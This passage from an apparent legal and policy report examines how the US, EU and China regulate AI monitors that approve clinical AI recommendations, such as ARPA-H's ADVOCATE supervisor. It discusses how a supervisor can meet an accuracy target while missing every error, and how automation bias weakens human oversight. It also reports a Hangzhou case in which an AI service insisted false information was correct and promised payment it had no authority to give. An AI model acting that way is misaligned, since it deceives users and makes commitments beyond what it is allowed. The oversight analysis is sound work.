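The supervisor could meet its 95% accuracy target without catching any errors. If 3% of the agent's outputs contained a serious error and the rest were sound, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time. ARPA-H does not define accuracy closely enough to rule this out, though the evaluators could do so by testing the supervisor on many known errors.

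Those evaluators come from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which has a contract to assess technical performance and clinical outcomes independently. Under the original schedule, a two-month evaluation using synthetic patients begins in month 9, and a second, comparing the agents with cardiologists, begins in month 21. Health systems then run 15 months of trials in which patients receive either the agent or usual care. These trials can show whether the whole arrangement helps patients, but they would not by themselves show how many errors the supervisor missed.

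ARPA-H tries to keep the supervisor independent by requiring its developers to train it separately from the patient-facing agents, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy". However, it excludes projects that build a new general-purpose model from scratch, so an agent and its supervisor could start from the same existing model unless their contracts prevent it. Both also learn from the same health systems' records. One of the patient-facing agents, Updoc's, will also have its own check, a set of rules written by clinicians that must validate each action before it happens.

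The developers of the patient-facing agents must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, which puts the deadline in 2028. For the supervisor, ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it instead as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status for tools that companies use to develop and evaluate devices. Qualification would support the supervisor's use as a measuring instrument, but it might not settle whether software that lets a prescription proceed is itself a device. On a plain reading of the four criteria, the decision-support exemption would not apply to the supervisor's approvals, because no professional receives them before the action takes place.

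None of this determines who is responsible when the supervisor approves a harmful action. The bidding document's table of contents has no heading on liability. ARPA-H does not address this question in its award announcement or in *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, where it tells bidders that it prefers more automation. The individual contracts may contain terms on responsibility, since ARPA-H invited bidders to propose changes to a sample agreement.

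Under the plan, several parties could be responsible. Each company answers to the FDA for the agent it submits. The health system controls the agent, defines which actions it may take, and must require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. A physician "prescribes" the agent to the patient, so the only human signature might be on the decision to use it, months before the harmful prescription. Stanford builds the supervisor. If the supervisor lets a dangerous dose through, the others could say they relied on it, and Stanford could say that the supervisor met its targets.

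John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. ARPA-H promised at the programme's launch that the supervisor would "ensure" safe and effective recommendations, but meeting a 95% target cannot guarantee that.

### Duties on hospitals and clinicians

FDA rules apply mainly to manufacturers, but another federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies directly to hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health care organizations that receive federal funds, including nearly all hospitals, from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers any tool they use to support clinical decisions, so it can cover a monitor that is not a medical device.

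Since May 1, 2025, a hospital has had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. In the running case, a recommender that uses the patient's age would trigger both duties. The hospital could use an ethics monitor's fairness check as part of its response, but it would still be responsible for meeting these duties. If the monitor also uses age, the hospital should check whether it approves harmful advice more often for older patients.

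The rule would probably not help this woman's family, because a dangerous monitor may not be discriminatory if it misses drug interactions equally often in patients of every age.

Some states require a clinician to take part in the decision. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. A monitor's approval cannot replace the human review in either state.

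Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care for a health insurer because it is not medically necessary. The law protects patients when a machine wrongly refuses care, but the woman in the running case died after a wrongful approval.

These rules were current at the end of 2025, and hospitals need to check for later amendments. The Texas law is closest to the running case, though a signature is weak evidence of a careful review. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) notes that physicians also remain answerable to state licensing boards when AI is involved.

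State law could also limit ADVOCATE. States decide who may prescribe drugs, so FDA authorization would not by itself allow an agent to change a patient's prescription without a clinician. Utah already has a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions. A health system that operates in several states might have to require a physician's signature in some but not others.

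## How the European Union regulates monitors of clinical AI

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review independently. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, software with a medical purpose is a device even if a physician checks everything it produces. A monitor that would avoid FDA review may therefore need a certificate in Europe. A second law, the AI Act, will add duties for makers and hospitals, but the main ones for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

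### How the device rules classify a monitor

Under the MDR, whether software is a device depends on its manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the label, instructions and advertising. A monitor that checks only consent and confidentiality probably isn't a device, but it probably becomes one if its sales brochure promises safer prescribing. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) reports that the official guidance now puts more emphasis on stating the purpose precisely.

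The law is clearer for a monitor that checks drug interactions. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a French case, *Snitem* (C-329/16), that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The ruling interpreted the law before the MDR, but its reasoning still seems to hold. The lookup table that could have saved the woman in the running case would therefore be a regulated device in the EU, though probably not in the United States.

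Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Makers can certify most class I software themselves. From class IIa upwards they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. The MDR offers three ways to classify a monitor:

| How the MDR treats the monitor | When | Class |
|---|---|---|
| As a device under Rule 11, the main rule for software | Clinicians use its information to decide on diagnosis or treatment | IIa; IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery; III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration |
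| As an accessory | It has no medical purpose of its own but helps particular devices perform theirs | Its own class, separate from the device it helps |
| As software that drives or influences another device | It controls or changes how that device works in use | The same class as that device |

If several rules fit, the strictest applies.

Rule 11 covers the monitor in the running case if the monitor checks for bodily harm, because the physician uses its approval in deciding whether to prescribe. Read literally, the rule puts the monitor in class III, since a wrong decision about the antibiotic can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11 revision 1, 2025) suggests a lower class. It classifies software by how far the information determines the decision and how serious the patient's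 condition is, and reserves class III for software that ranks highest on both. A monitor that approves treatment for a urinary infection would probably fall in class IIa, or perhaps IIb given the patient's heart failure. The group represents the EU's governments, but its guidance does not bind the courts.

Rule 11 also has a provision on software that monitors physiological processes, but it is irrelevant to ethics monitors. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the group regards it as a specific rule for products that only monitor such processes, like heart-rate trackers.

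Most monitors fit the accessory category badly. A monitor that works with any recommender does not assist a particular device, and a confidentiality check does not help a recommender choose an antibiotic. The rule on influencing another device fits better when the monitor blocks or rewrites outputs, as the guardrail agent in Google's g-AMIE does. Such a monitor would have to meet the standard for the recommender's class. But the usual examples of the rule are programs that control hardware, and it is uncertain whether it covers a program that checks another program.

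If the recommender's maker builds the monitor into it, the maker has to separate modules with a medical purpose from those without one. Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* reports that the revised guidance covers such modular software in more detail. A maker might try to draw the boundary so that the certificate does not cover an ethics module.

The MDR goes somewhat further than the American rules, which do not clearly require the maker of the monitor or the maker of the recommender to show how the two products perform together. If a maker intends its device for use with other devices or equipment, the MDR requires the whole combination to be safe. A monitor needs a recommender to be useful, so if the monitor is a device, its maker should have evidence of how it performs with the recommenders it supports.

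A hospital that builds its own monitor can avoid certification. The MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, provided they meet the basic safety requirements, the hospital has a suitable quality system, and no equivalent product on the market would serve its patients as well. As more companies sell monitors, hospitals will find the last condition harder to meet.

### When a monitor is a high-risk system

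The AI Act attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk under the Act's product rules if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess that device. MDCG 2025-6, the official guidance on how the AI Act and the device rules fit together, applies this test to medical devices. A monitor in any class from IIa up is therefore high-risk in its own right. A monitor that a hospital built under the exemption appears to fall outside this high-risk category, because no notified body has to assess it.

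The term "safety component" matters when a monitor is not itself a medical device but is part of a recommender that is one. EU legislators clarified the term in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. A system that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify.

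A built-in monitor that screens for dangerous prescriptions is plainly a safety component. An ethics-only monitor has a different purpose, so its status depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone. The ethics-only monitor that approved the trimethoprim did not malfunction, because it was not designed to check drug interactions. A consent check that missed a patient's refusal of surgery would have failed at its own task, and the patient could be physically harmed. Some ethics monitors may therefore qualify as safety components because of their consent checks, even though they do not protect against dangerous drug combinations.

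The amended Act lets a monitor's maker define its intended purpose, but it also classifies any component whose failure would endanger health as a safety component, whatever the maker calls it. A maker that describes its monitor as a quality-control tool might therefore not avoid the high-risk label.

### The law in December 2026

The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Omnibus moved the start date for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For uses the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, it moved the date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Legislators blamed delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised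 rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on July 27.

*EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that people may now use these systems for years without the protections they had been promised. The delay could last much longer for some products, because a company that lawfully sells a single unit of a monitor before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, which may help patients in public hospitals. Nobody yet knows whether replacing the language model inside a monitor would count as a significant change, though it could greatly alter the miss rate.

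Makers and hospitals already have a milder duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A hospital could meet this duty with a short course on automation bias.

The rules could change again before 2028. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, alongside the product law. Most of these duties do not apply directly to products covered by Section B, and legislators are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. The industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, reports in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the product laws, while the Council,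 which represents the member states, wanted the two sets of rules to apply in parallel.

The dispute has continued in a separate reform of the device rules, which the Commission proposed on December 16, 2025. The proposal includes a change to Annex I, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Parliament's health committee voted on its version, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn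 money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. The proposal was not yet law because Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a final text.

The outcome matters to hospitals because the MDR mainly regulates companies that make and sell devices and barely covers how hospitals use them. If medical devices moved to Section B, the AI Act's duties for hospitals would largely disappear unless lawmakers rewrote them for the device rules. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties where device law already gives equal protection, and requires it to specify which ones by August 2, 2027. That power covers the articles on human oversight and component suppliers, but not the one on hospitals.

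### Whether a monitor counts as human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

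Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, so an automated monitor cannot be the overseer. Where legislators wanted a second check on a single decision, they required people to do it. For example, if police identify someone with remote face recognition, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

A monitor can still help the overseer. Article 14 allows the maker to build oversight measures into the product, and a good measure would be a screen that displayed the spironolactone and the date of the last potassium test. A screen that showed only "approved" might make the physician less careful, as a silent checker seems to have done with the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. Makers should test how the monitor affects physicians' care in checking before claiming that it supports oversight.

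It is less certain whether a person must see every recommendation. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it contains no general rule that somebody must read each output. A maker could argue that a monitor may release routine recommendations while a clinician watches the overall pattern and handles the exceptions, much as ARPA-H plans for ADVOCATE. That may be acceptable for appointment reminders, but it seems inadequate for a prescription that can stop a patient's heart within days, because the clinician would see the pattern too late to help her.

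A monitor that is itself high-risk also needs human oversight. If its approvals go straight to a busy physician and nobody reviews a sample of them, then arguably nobody is overseeing the monitor, even though the physician is overseeing the prescriptions.

### Duties between suppliers, and duties of the hospital

Article 25 of the AI Act divides duties along the supply chain. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market under its own name is the "provider" and is responsible for compliance. A company that supplies the provider with a model, tool or component must agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help needed to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component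 is a general-purpose AI model.

In the running case, the hospital bought the recommender and the monitor separately. Neither company supplies the other, so Article 25 gives neither a right to the other's test results, and only the hospital deals with both. If the recommender's maker had bought the monitor and built it in, Article 25 would entitle that maker to the information it needed, which should include the monitor's known blind spots.

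The hospital itself becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Letting the monitor check every prescription against the record, when the recommender's instructions require a physician to do so, might be a substantial modification. The hospital would then be responsible for the whole system's compliance. The original maker would have to cooperate and disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Merely displaying an approval next to a recommendation seems unlikely to count as a substantial modification.

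Otherwise the hospital is a "deployer" under Article 26. It must assign people to oversight, follow the makers' instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that normal use endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities.

These duties depend heavily on what the makers disclose. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. A monitor's maker could try to meet the accuracy requirement with an overall figure, so a hospital that wants the miss rate should ask for it separately.

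### The SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the running case the physician signs, so the hospital would argue that a human made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a December 2023 ruling on credit scores, which may affect monitors.

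Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for her, and she asked the agency to explain its data and delete some of it. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

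The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know.

That reasoning fits a monitor's approval in one respect. The physician cannot explain why the monitor approved the prescription, and the party that could explain it would say that the physician made the decision. In a later case, C-203/22, the Court held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A patient with that right could learn that nobody had set the monitor to check drug interactions.

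But proving that the physician relied heavily on the approval would be difficult. The illustrative monitor approves 855 sound recommendations and 10 harmful ones. A physician who catches 6 of the 10 and accepts everything else signs 99.3% of the approved recommendations, while one who never reads them signs 100%, so a high signing rate is weak evidence of heavy reliance. Better evidence would be how often physicians sign recommendations that the monitor wrongly approved, or whether they open the medication list before signing.

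The recommender's proposal also resembles the credit score more than the monitor's approval does. The proposal determined which drug the patient would receive, and the approval only failed to stop it. A block by the monitor would be a closer analogy than an approval, because a patient denied treatment is in much the same position as the woman denied a loan.

Even if the ruling applied to approvals, it might not shift responsibility to the monitor's maker. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business and was the "controller" of the data, the party that decides why and how to process them. A vendor that runs a monitor on a hospital's instructions is normally a "processor" acting for the hospital. The automated decision would then be the hospital's, and the hospital could no longer argue that its physician had made it. The vendor's position would be much the same as before.

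A broad reading of Article 22 would also have awkward consequences. The article allows automated decisions based on health data only with safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals would have to meet these conditions for any recommendation that physicians tend to accept. Courts may hesitate to adopt this reading, and the Court of Justice limited its answer to credit scores and contracts.

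The ruling would be least useful to the family in the running case, because the GDPR does not cover the data of people who have died. Member states can make their own rules for that data, so the family would probably have to rely on national law to see the patient's records.

### The running case in a European hospital

The table compares the rules that would apply if the woman had died in an EU hospital in December 2026 with those that would apply to a death after August 2028 under the AI Act as it stands. It assumes that a notified body has to assess both products, except where noted.

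| Party | Main duties in December 2026 | What the AI Act would add from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the recommender | Certification, clinical evidence, surveillance after sale, and reporting a suspected device-related death within ten days of learning of it | Risk management, logging, declared accuracy, design for human oversight |
| Maker of the monitor | The same if the monitor checks for bodily harm; probably no MDR duties if it checks only ethics | The same if the monitor is high-risk; otherwise very little |
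| Hospital | Data protection, support for staff training in AI, national health law | Competent overseers, suitable input data, logs, suspending and reporting a dangerous system |
| Physician | National professional rules | None directly if employed; a physician in independent practice is a deployer |
| Pharmacist | National professional rules | None, unless the pharmacy uses AI itself |

The makers' legal position in 2026 depends on what they promised and tested. If the recommender's maker included patients with heart failure and kidney disease in the product's intended purpose without evidence on such patients, it has a serious problem under the MDR. The monitor's maker has the same problem if it offered a drug-safety check that did not work. If it sold an ethics-only product and described it honestly, it may not have broken any rules.

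The hospital's exposure would grow most after August 2028. If its data feed left out the medication list, it would probably breach the duty on input data, because it controlled the feed. If it had switched off the monitor's drug-safety check against the maker's instructions, it would breach the duty to follow them. It is harder to say whether the physician's forty signatures before lunch would put the hospital in breach, because Article 26 lists competence, training, authority and support but does not mention time. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the necessary support.

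Any fine would go to the state. Compensation depends on national law and, for claims against the makers, on the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for the uses it lists separately, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. Software that recommends antibiotics is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is listed, so the woman would not have had that right even if she had survived.

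## How China assigns responsibility for AI-checked medical advice

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk medical AI but does not settle whether a person must look at every recommendation. Chinese rules are more definite about prescriptions. A doctor treating patients online must issue each prescription personally, and a hospital pharmacist must approve it before anyone dispenses the drug. Pharmacists have used software to help with this review for years, and that software is the closest existing equivalent to the monitor in the running case.

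China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) supervises companies that make medical devices, and the National Health Commission supervises hospitals and their staff.

### When a monitor is a medical device

Whether China regulates software as a medical device depends heavily on the kind of data the software uses. *Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (Mok, 2021) summarizes the NMPA's 2021 classification principles. They define AI medical software as standalone software that uses AI for a medical purpose and relies on "medical device data", which are the images and measurements that medical devices produce. Software that works only from other information, such as a patient's account of her symptoms or the written conclusions of a test report, falls outside the device rules.

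A monitor that reads patient records is close to that boundary. Most of the record in the running case is text, including diagnoses, notes and a drug list, but a laboratory analyser measured the potassium level. The regulator's 2019 review points for deep-learning software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, treat software as relying on device data even if it combines them with other data. On that reading, a monitor that checks the potassium value could be a device. Its maker could reply that the monitor only reads a figure from a report, and that analysing device data is not its core function. A monitor that checks only consent and confidentiality is probably not a device on either view.

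The recommender raises the same difficulty because it works from a described symptom and a written record. Read literally, the device rules might not cover it, even though it proposes drugs.

If the monitor is a device, it probably belongs in Class III, the highest of China's three risk classes. According to *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021), the principles put software in that class if it assists decisions, for example by giving medication guidance, and its algorithm has "low maturity". An algorithm has low maturity if no product on the market uses it or nobody has yet proved it safe and effective. Software that only processes or measures data for reference goes in Class II, but a verdict on a prescription seems much closer to medication guidance.

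The NMPA's device review centre added a guideline on registering AI devices in March 2022. Makers must document the quality of their data, how they trained the algorithm and how well it performs. Under the guideline, changing the algorithm normally requires a new approval, while retraining it on fresh data requires one only if its performance on the same test set changes by a statistically significant amount. A company that replaced the language model inside a registered monitor would therefore probably need a new approval, though EU law is much less clear on this point.

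The guideline predates ChatGPT and does not deal with one AI system approving another's advice. Newer measures have begun to cover language models. 经济参考报's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026), a newspaper report, mentions new NMPA rules on medical large models without naming them. It also reports that a chest CT product became the first device built on a medical large model to enter the NMPA's special review channel for innovative devices, a step towards approval. By October 2025 the NMPA had approved more than 110 Class III deep-learning programs, for data such as CT scans, X-rays and retinal photographs. A 2025 government call for projects, 南京市工业和信息化局's *2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, invites companies to develop diagnostic aids that use large models and agents.

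The NMPA has also tightened its inspections. Since November 1, 2026, inspectors have assessed makers of standalone medical software on 203 items, 41 of them critical, according to 中国新闻网's *国家药监局印发《医疗器械生产质量管理规范独立软件检查指导原则》* (2026). On November 10, the agency's inspection centre published further inspection points for AI devices (医疗器械创新网, *《人工智能医疗器械检查要点》发布*, 2026). These also cover AI components, so inspectors could examine a monitor built into a registered recommender, but they would have no reason to inspect the maker of a separate monitor that is not a medical device.

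Approved products come with limits on their use. The Beijing city government (北京市人民政府) lists among its registrations software that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Only trained physicians may use it, and it may not be the sole basis for a clinical decision. This restriction plainly implies that the physician contributes some judgement, so a physician who relied on a recommender and a monitor together would have a weak defence in arguing that neither was the only basis.

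### The doctor has to decide

The clearest limits on AI come from trial rules for internet care that the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued in February 2022 (国家卫生健康委, *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知*, 2022). Article 13 forbids AI software from impersonating or replacing the doctor. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue each prescription personally and prohibits using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules cover only internet care, not hospital wards or face-to-face clinics.

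It is unclear whether the ban covers a draft that a doctor then signs. On a strict reading, the recommender in the running case generated the prescription as soon as it filled in the drug and the dose. On a looser reading, the text was only a suggestion until the physician adopted it. The looser reading is reasonable if the physician read the record and considered other antibiotics, but hard to defend if the physician signed forty drafts in one morning. The monitor's approval makes no difference because the monitor is also a machine.

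Local authorities have repeated the ban on AI-generated prescriptions. Beijing included it in a draft rule in August 2023 (Liang, 2023, *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*). Hunan province banned them in February 2025, while health care providers were rushing to adopt generative AI (Radio Free Asia, 2025, *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions*). A monitor with a compliance check, like the Chinese-built model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, could help enforce the ban.

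The 2022 rules do give AI one supervisory task, although the doctor still has to make each decision. Article 25 encourages provinces to set criteria for reasonable online care and to use AI to analyse what hospitals do. The provincial platforms collect prescriptions, patient records and reports of adverse events. A province could therefore notice that doctors at many hospitals were prescribing trimethoprim to patients on spironolactone, a pattern that a single hospital might miss.

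Later policy promotes AI but leaves medical decisions to physicians. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and four other government bodies published a plan for AI in health care. They want AI decision aids in nearly all primary care by 2030, and in common use at larger hospitals. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports that a national standards committee released draft security guidelines for AI in health care in June 2026, and that physicians remain the decision-makers under them. Guidelines of this kind are advisory even once final.

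Chinese law licenses only people as doctors, although some publicity suggests otherwise. 经济参考报 reports that the company Shukun has AI "digital doctors" working "with a licence" at two hospitals, but this cannot mean that the software may practise medicine.

In *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新*, an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, 陈 and 王 (2024) question whether the doctor's signature should be compulsory. They observe that regulators in most countries treat medical AI as an aid, so a physician has to confirm the result and bears legal responsibility for it. They cite the World Health Organization's advice that software may work independently in diagnosing tuberculosis, and they propose reforms for particular low-risk uses. Prescribing for a patient with heart failure and kidney disease would probably not be among the first uses to consider.

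### Prescription review by pharmacists and software

Chinese hospitals had to deal with automated checking well before language models. 中国政府网's *医疗机构处方审核规范* (2018), the official standard for reviewing prescriptions, applies to larger hospitals and is a reference for smaller institutions. Every prescription must pass review before the hospital can charge for it or dispense the drug. The reviewing pharmacist must have at least three years' dispensing experience, complete training and pass an examination.

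Article 6 makes the pharmacist the "first person responsible" for prescription review and requires pharmacists to check the items in a prescription one by one. Hospitals may use software to assist them, but pharmacists must manually review whatever the software flags or cannot check. The article does not specify what pharmacists must do with prescriptions the software passes.

| Result of the software check | What the pharmacist must do |
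|---|---|
| The software flags a problem | Review the prescription manually and, if it is unsuitable, contact the doctor |
| The software cannot check something | Review that part manually |
| The software finds no problem | Sign the prescription; Article 6 leaves unclear whether the pharmacist must read it first |

There are good arguments for both readings of the last row. The duty to check every item has no exception for software, and Article 12 requires a pharmacist's signature before any prescription proceeds. But if pharmacists had to read everything, the rules would not need to single out flagged cases for manual review. Article 16 also tells hospitals to spot-check prescriptions that software has reviewed, which makes most sense if nobody read them beforehand.

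*Practice and effect of prescription pre-audit in a maternal and child health hospital* (*妇幼专科医院开展处方前置审核的实践与效果*) compares the year before West China Second University Hospital introduced review software with the year after. With the software running, pharmacists reviewed only 1.57% of inpatient orders and 0.19% of outpatient and emergency prescriptions. The share that met the hospital's standards rose from 98.27% to 98.48% for outpatient prescriptions and from 96.61% to 97.45% for inpatient orders.

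Those gains are modest and may have other causes, since the second year included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures also show roughly how much the software missed. Out of every 10,000 outpatient prescriptions, 152 were substandard and pharmacists reviewed only 19. Even if all 19 were substandard, the other 133, or seven in eight, were never reviewed by a pharmacist, the person responsible for catching them. Many of these probably had harmless faults of form, and a women's and children's hospital sees few patients like the woman in the running case.

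*Information Audit of Outpatient and Emergency Prescriptions in Healthcare Institutions*, a paper by Chinese pharmacists' associations, describes a sharp increase in the number of prescriptions. No pharmacy can hire enough experienced reviewers to read them all closely, so a pharmacist can be responsible for thousands of decisions that were in practice made by software.

The standard gives duties to the hospital as well as the pharmacist. Under Article 8, the hospital must write the software's rules or review and confirm them, and each rule needs a clear clinical source. A hospital that buys a rule-based checker therefore cannot blame a missing rule entirely on the vendor. The requirement is much harder to apply to a trained language model, which has no list of rules to confirm. A hospital could test such a model on known drug interactions and approve the results, but it is doubtful whether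 that satisfies Article 8.

Article 8 also calls for systems that supply reviewers with test results, medical history and previous drugs. Article 15 lists what the review must cover, including clinically significant interactions and drugs unsuitable for older people or for patients with impaired organs. The prescription in the running case raises all three concerns. A pharmacist who finds a serious error must refuse to dispense the drug, inform the doctor and record the problem. If the doctor rejects a less serious objection, the pharmacist records the disagreement for later evaluation.

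Hospitals must measure at least how many prescriptions they review, how often they intervene and how many prescriptions are appropriate. They don't have to measure how many dangerous prescriptions get through, so a hospital whose software checks every prescription could score 100% for review without knowing that number. The spot checks could supply it if they were large enough, but the standard sets no sample size.

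### Ethics review before a monitor reaches patients

Developers may need approval from an ethics committee as well as from the device regulator. Trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require organisations that work in medicine or AI to set up a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive matters. The committee must follow up on projects it has approved, normally at least once a year.

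Outside experts must also re-examine the committee's decision for a list of high-risk projects, which includes the development of highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. A monitor that released prescriptions without a human signature would probably qualify. The monitor in the running case might not, because a physician formally makes the decision, even if the physician barely checks the recommendation. The industry ministry proposed separate measures for AI in August 2025.

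These committees judge whether a project is acceptable, which is different from judging whether a monitor's verdicts are correct. Device reviewers may not check the verdicts either. Under the 2019 review points, AI ethics was outside the technical review, and makers were to consider the relevant rules themselves. A company could therefore get an ethics committee's approval for its ethics monitor without anyone outside the company measuring how often the monitor misses a breach of consent.

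### Compensation under the Civil Code

A family seeking compensation would mainly use Articles 1218 to 1223 of China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. Under Article 1218, the medical institution must pay if it or its staff were at fault and the patient was harmed, so the family claims from the hospital, not from the doctor or pharmacist. Article 1221 defines the usual kind of fault as care below the medical standard of the time. Article 1191 lets an employer recover money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

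Article 1219 requires staff to explain the patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special tests or treatments. A common antibiotic is unlikely to need a consent form, but failing to warn her about the danger to her potassium level might breach the general duty to explain. Article 1220 makes an exception to the consent rules for emergencies, but it does not apply to a urinary infection.

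Article 1222 could help the family most. Under it, the court presumes that the hospital was at fault if the hospital broke laws, regulations or norms on diagnosis and treatment, or if it hid, lost, forged or destroyed the records. The family would argue that the prescription-review standard is one of those norms. The hospital could answer that a rule on pharmacy procedure is not a norm of treatment, but this seems weak because the review is meant to protect patients from unsafe drugs. Even with the presumption, the family has to show that the breach caused the death.

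Article 1223 covers defective medical devices. The patient can claim from the maker or the hospital without proving that the maker was careless, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the maker responsible. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation on medical harm, a maker or hospital that denies liability must prove that the device had no defect. If a defective device and careless treatment together caused the harm, the patient can hold the hospital and the maker jointly liable.

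The kind of data a monitor reads can therefore affect who must compensate the family after a patient dies. If the monitor counts as a device because it analyses the potassium measurement, its maker faces liability without proof of fault. If it reads only text and is not a device, the family may have to prove fault. A maker could reduce its regulatory work and liability by building a monitor that ignores laboratory measurements, but that monitor would protect patients less.

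Article 34 of the 2022 rules determines which institution is liable for online care. An internet hospital that exists separately and has its own licence is itself liable, while an ordinary hospital is liable for an internet hospital that it runs as a second name. Companies that work with an internet hospital bear responsibility according to their agreements. An agreement can divide the cost between a hospital and a software company, but the patient has no say in it and may never see it. In *中国におけるインターネット医療の法規制*, the legal scholar 周 criticises Chinese law for leaving the status of the participants unclear and allocating responsibility among them poorly.

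### The Hangzhou ruling on false AI output

No Chinese statute settles how courts should treat wrong answers from generative AI, but a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling made public in January 2026 gives some indication. A man had asked an AI service about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the service still described the information as correct and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the service's operator for 9,999 yuan and lost.

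The court first dealt with the promise of payment. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding commitment, and the company had not authorized it to make one on its behalf. By the same logic, a monitor's approval is not a guarantee from its maker unless the maker gave one in its contract or advertising.

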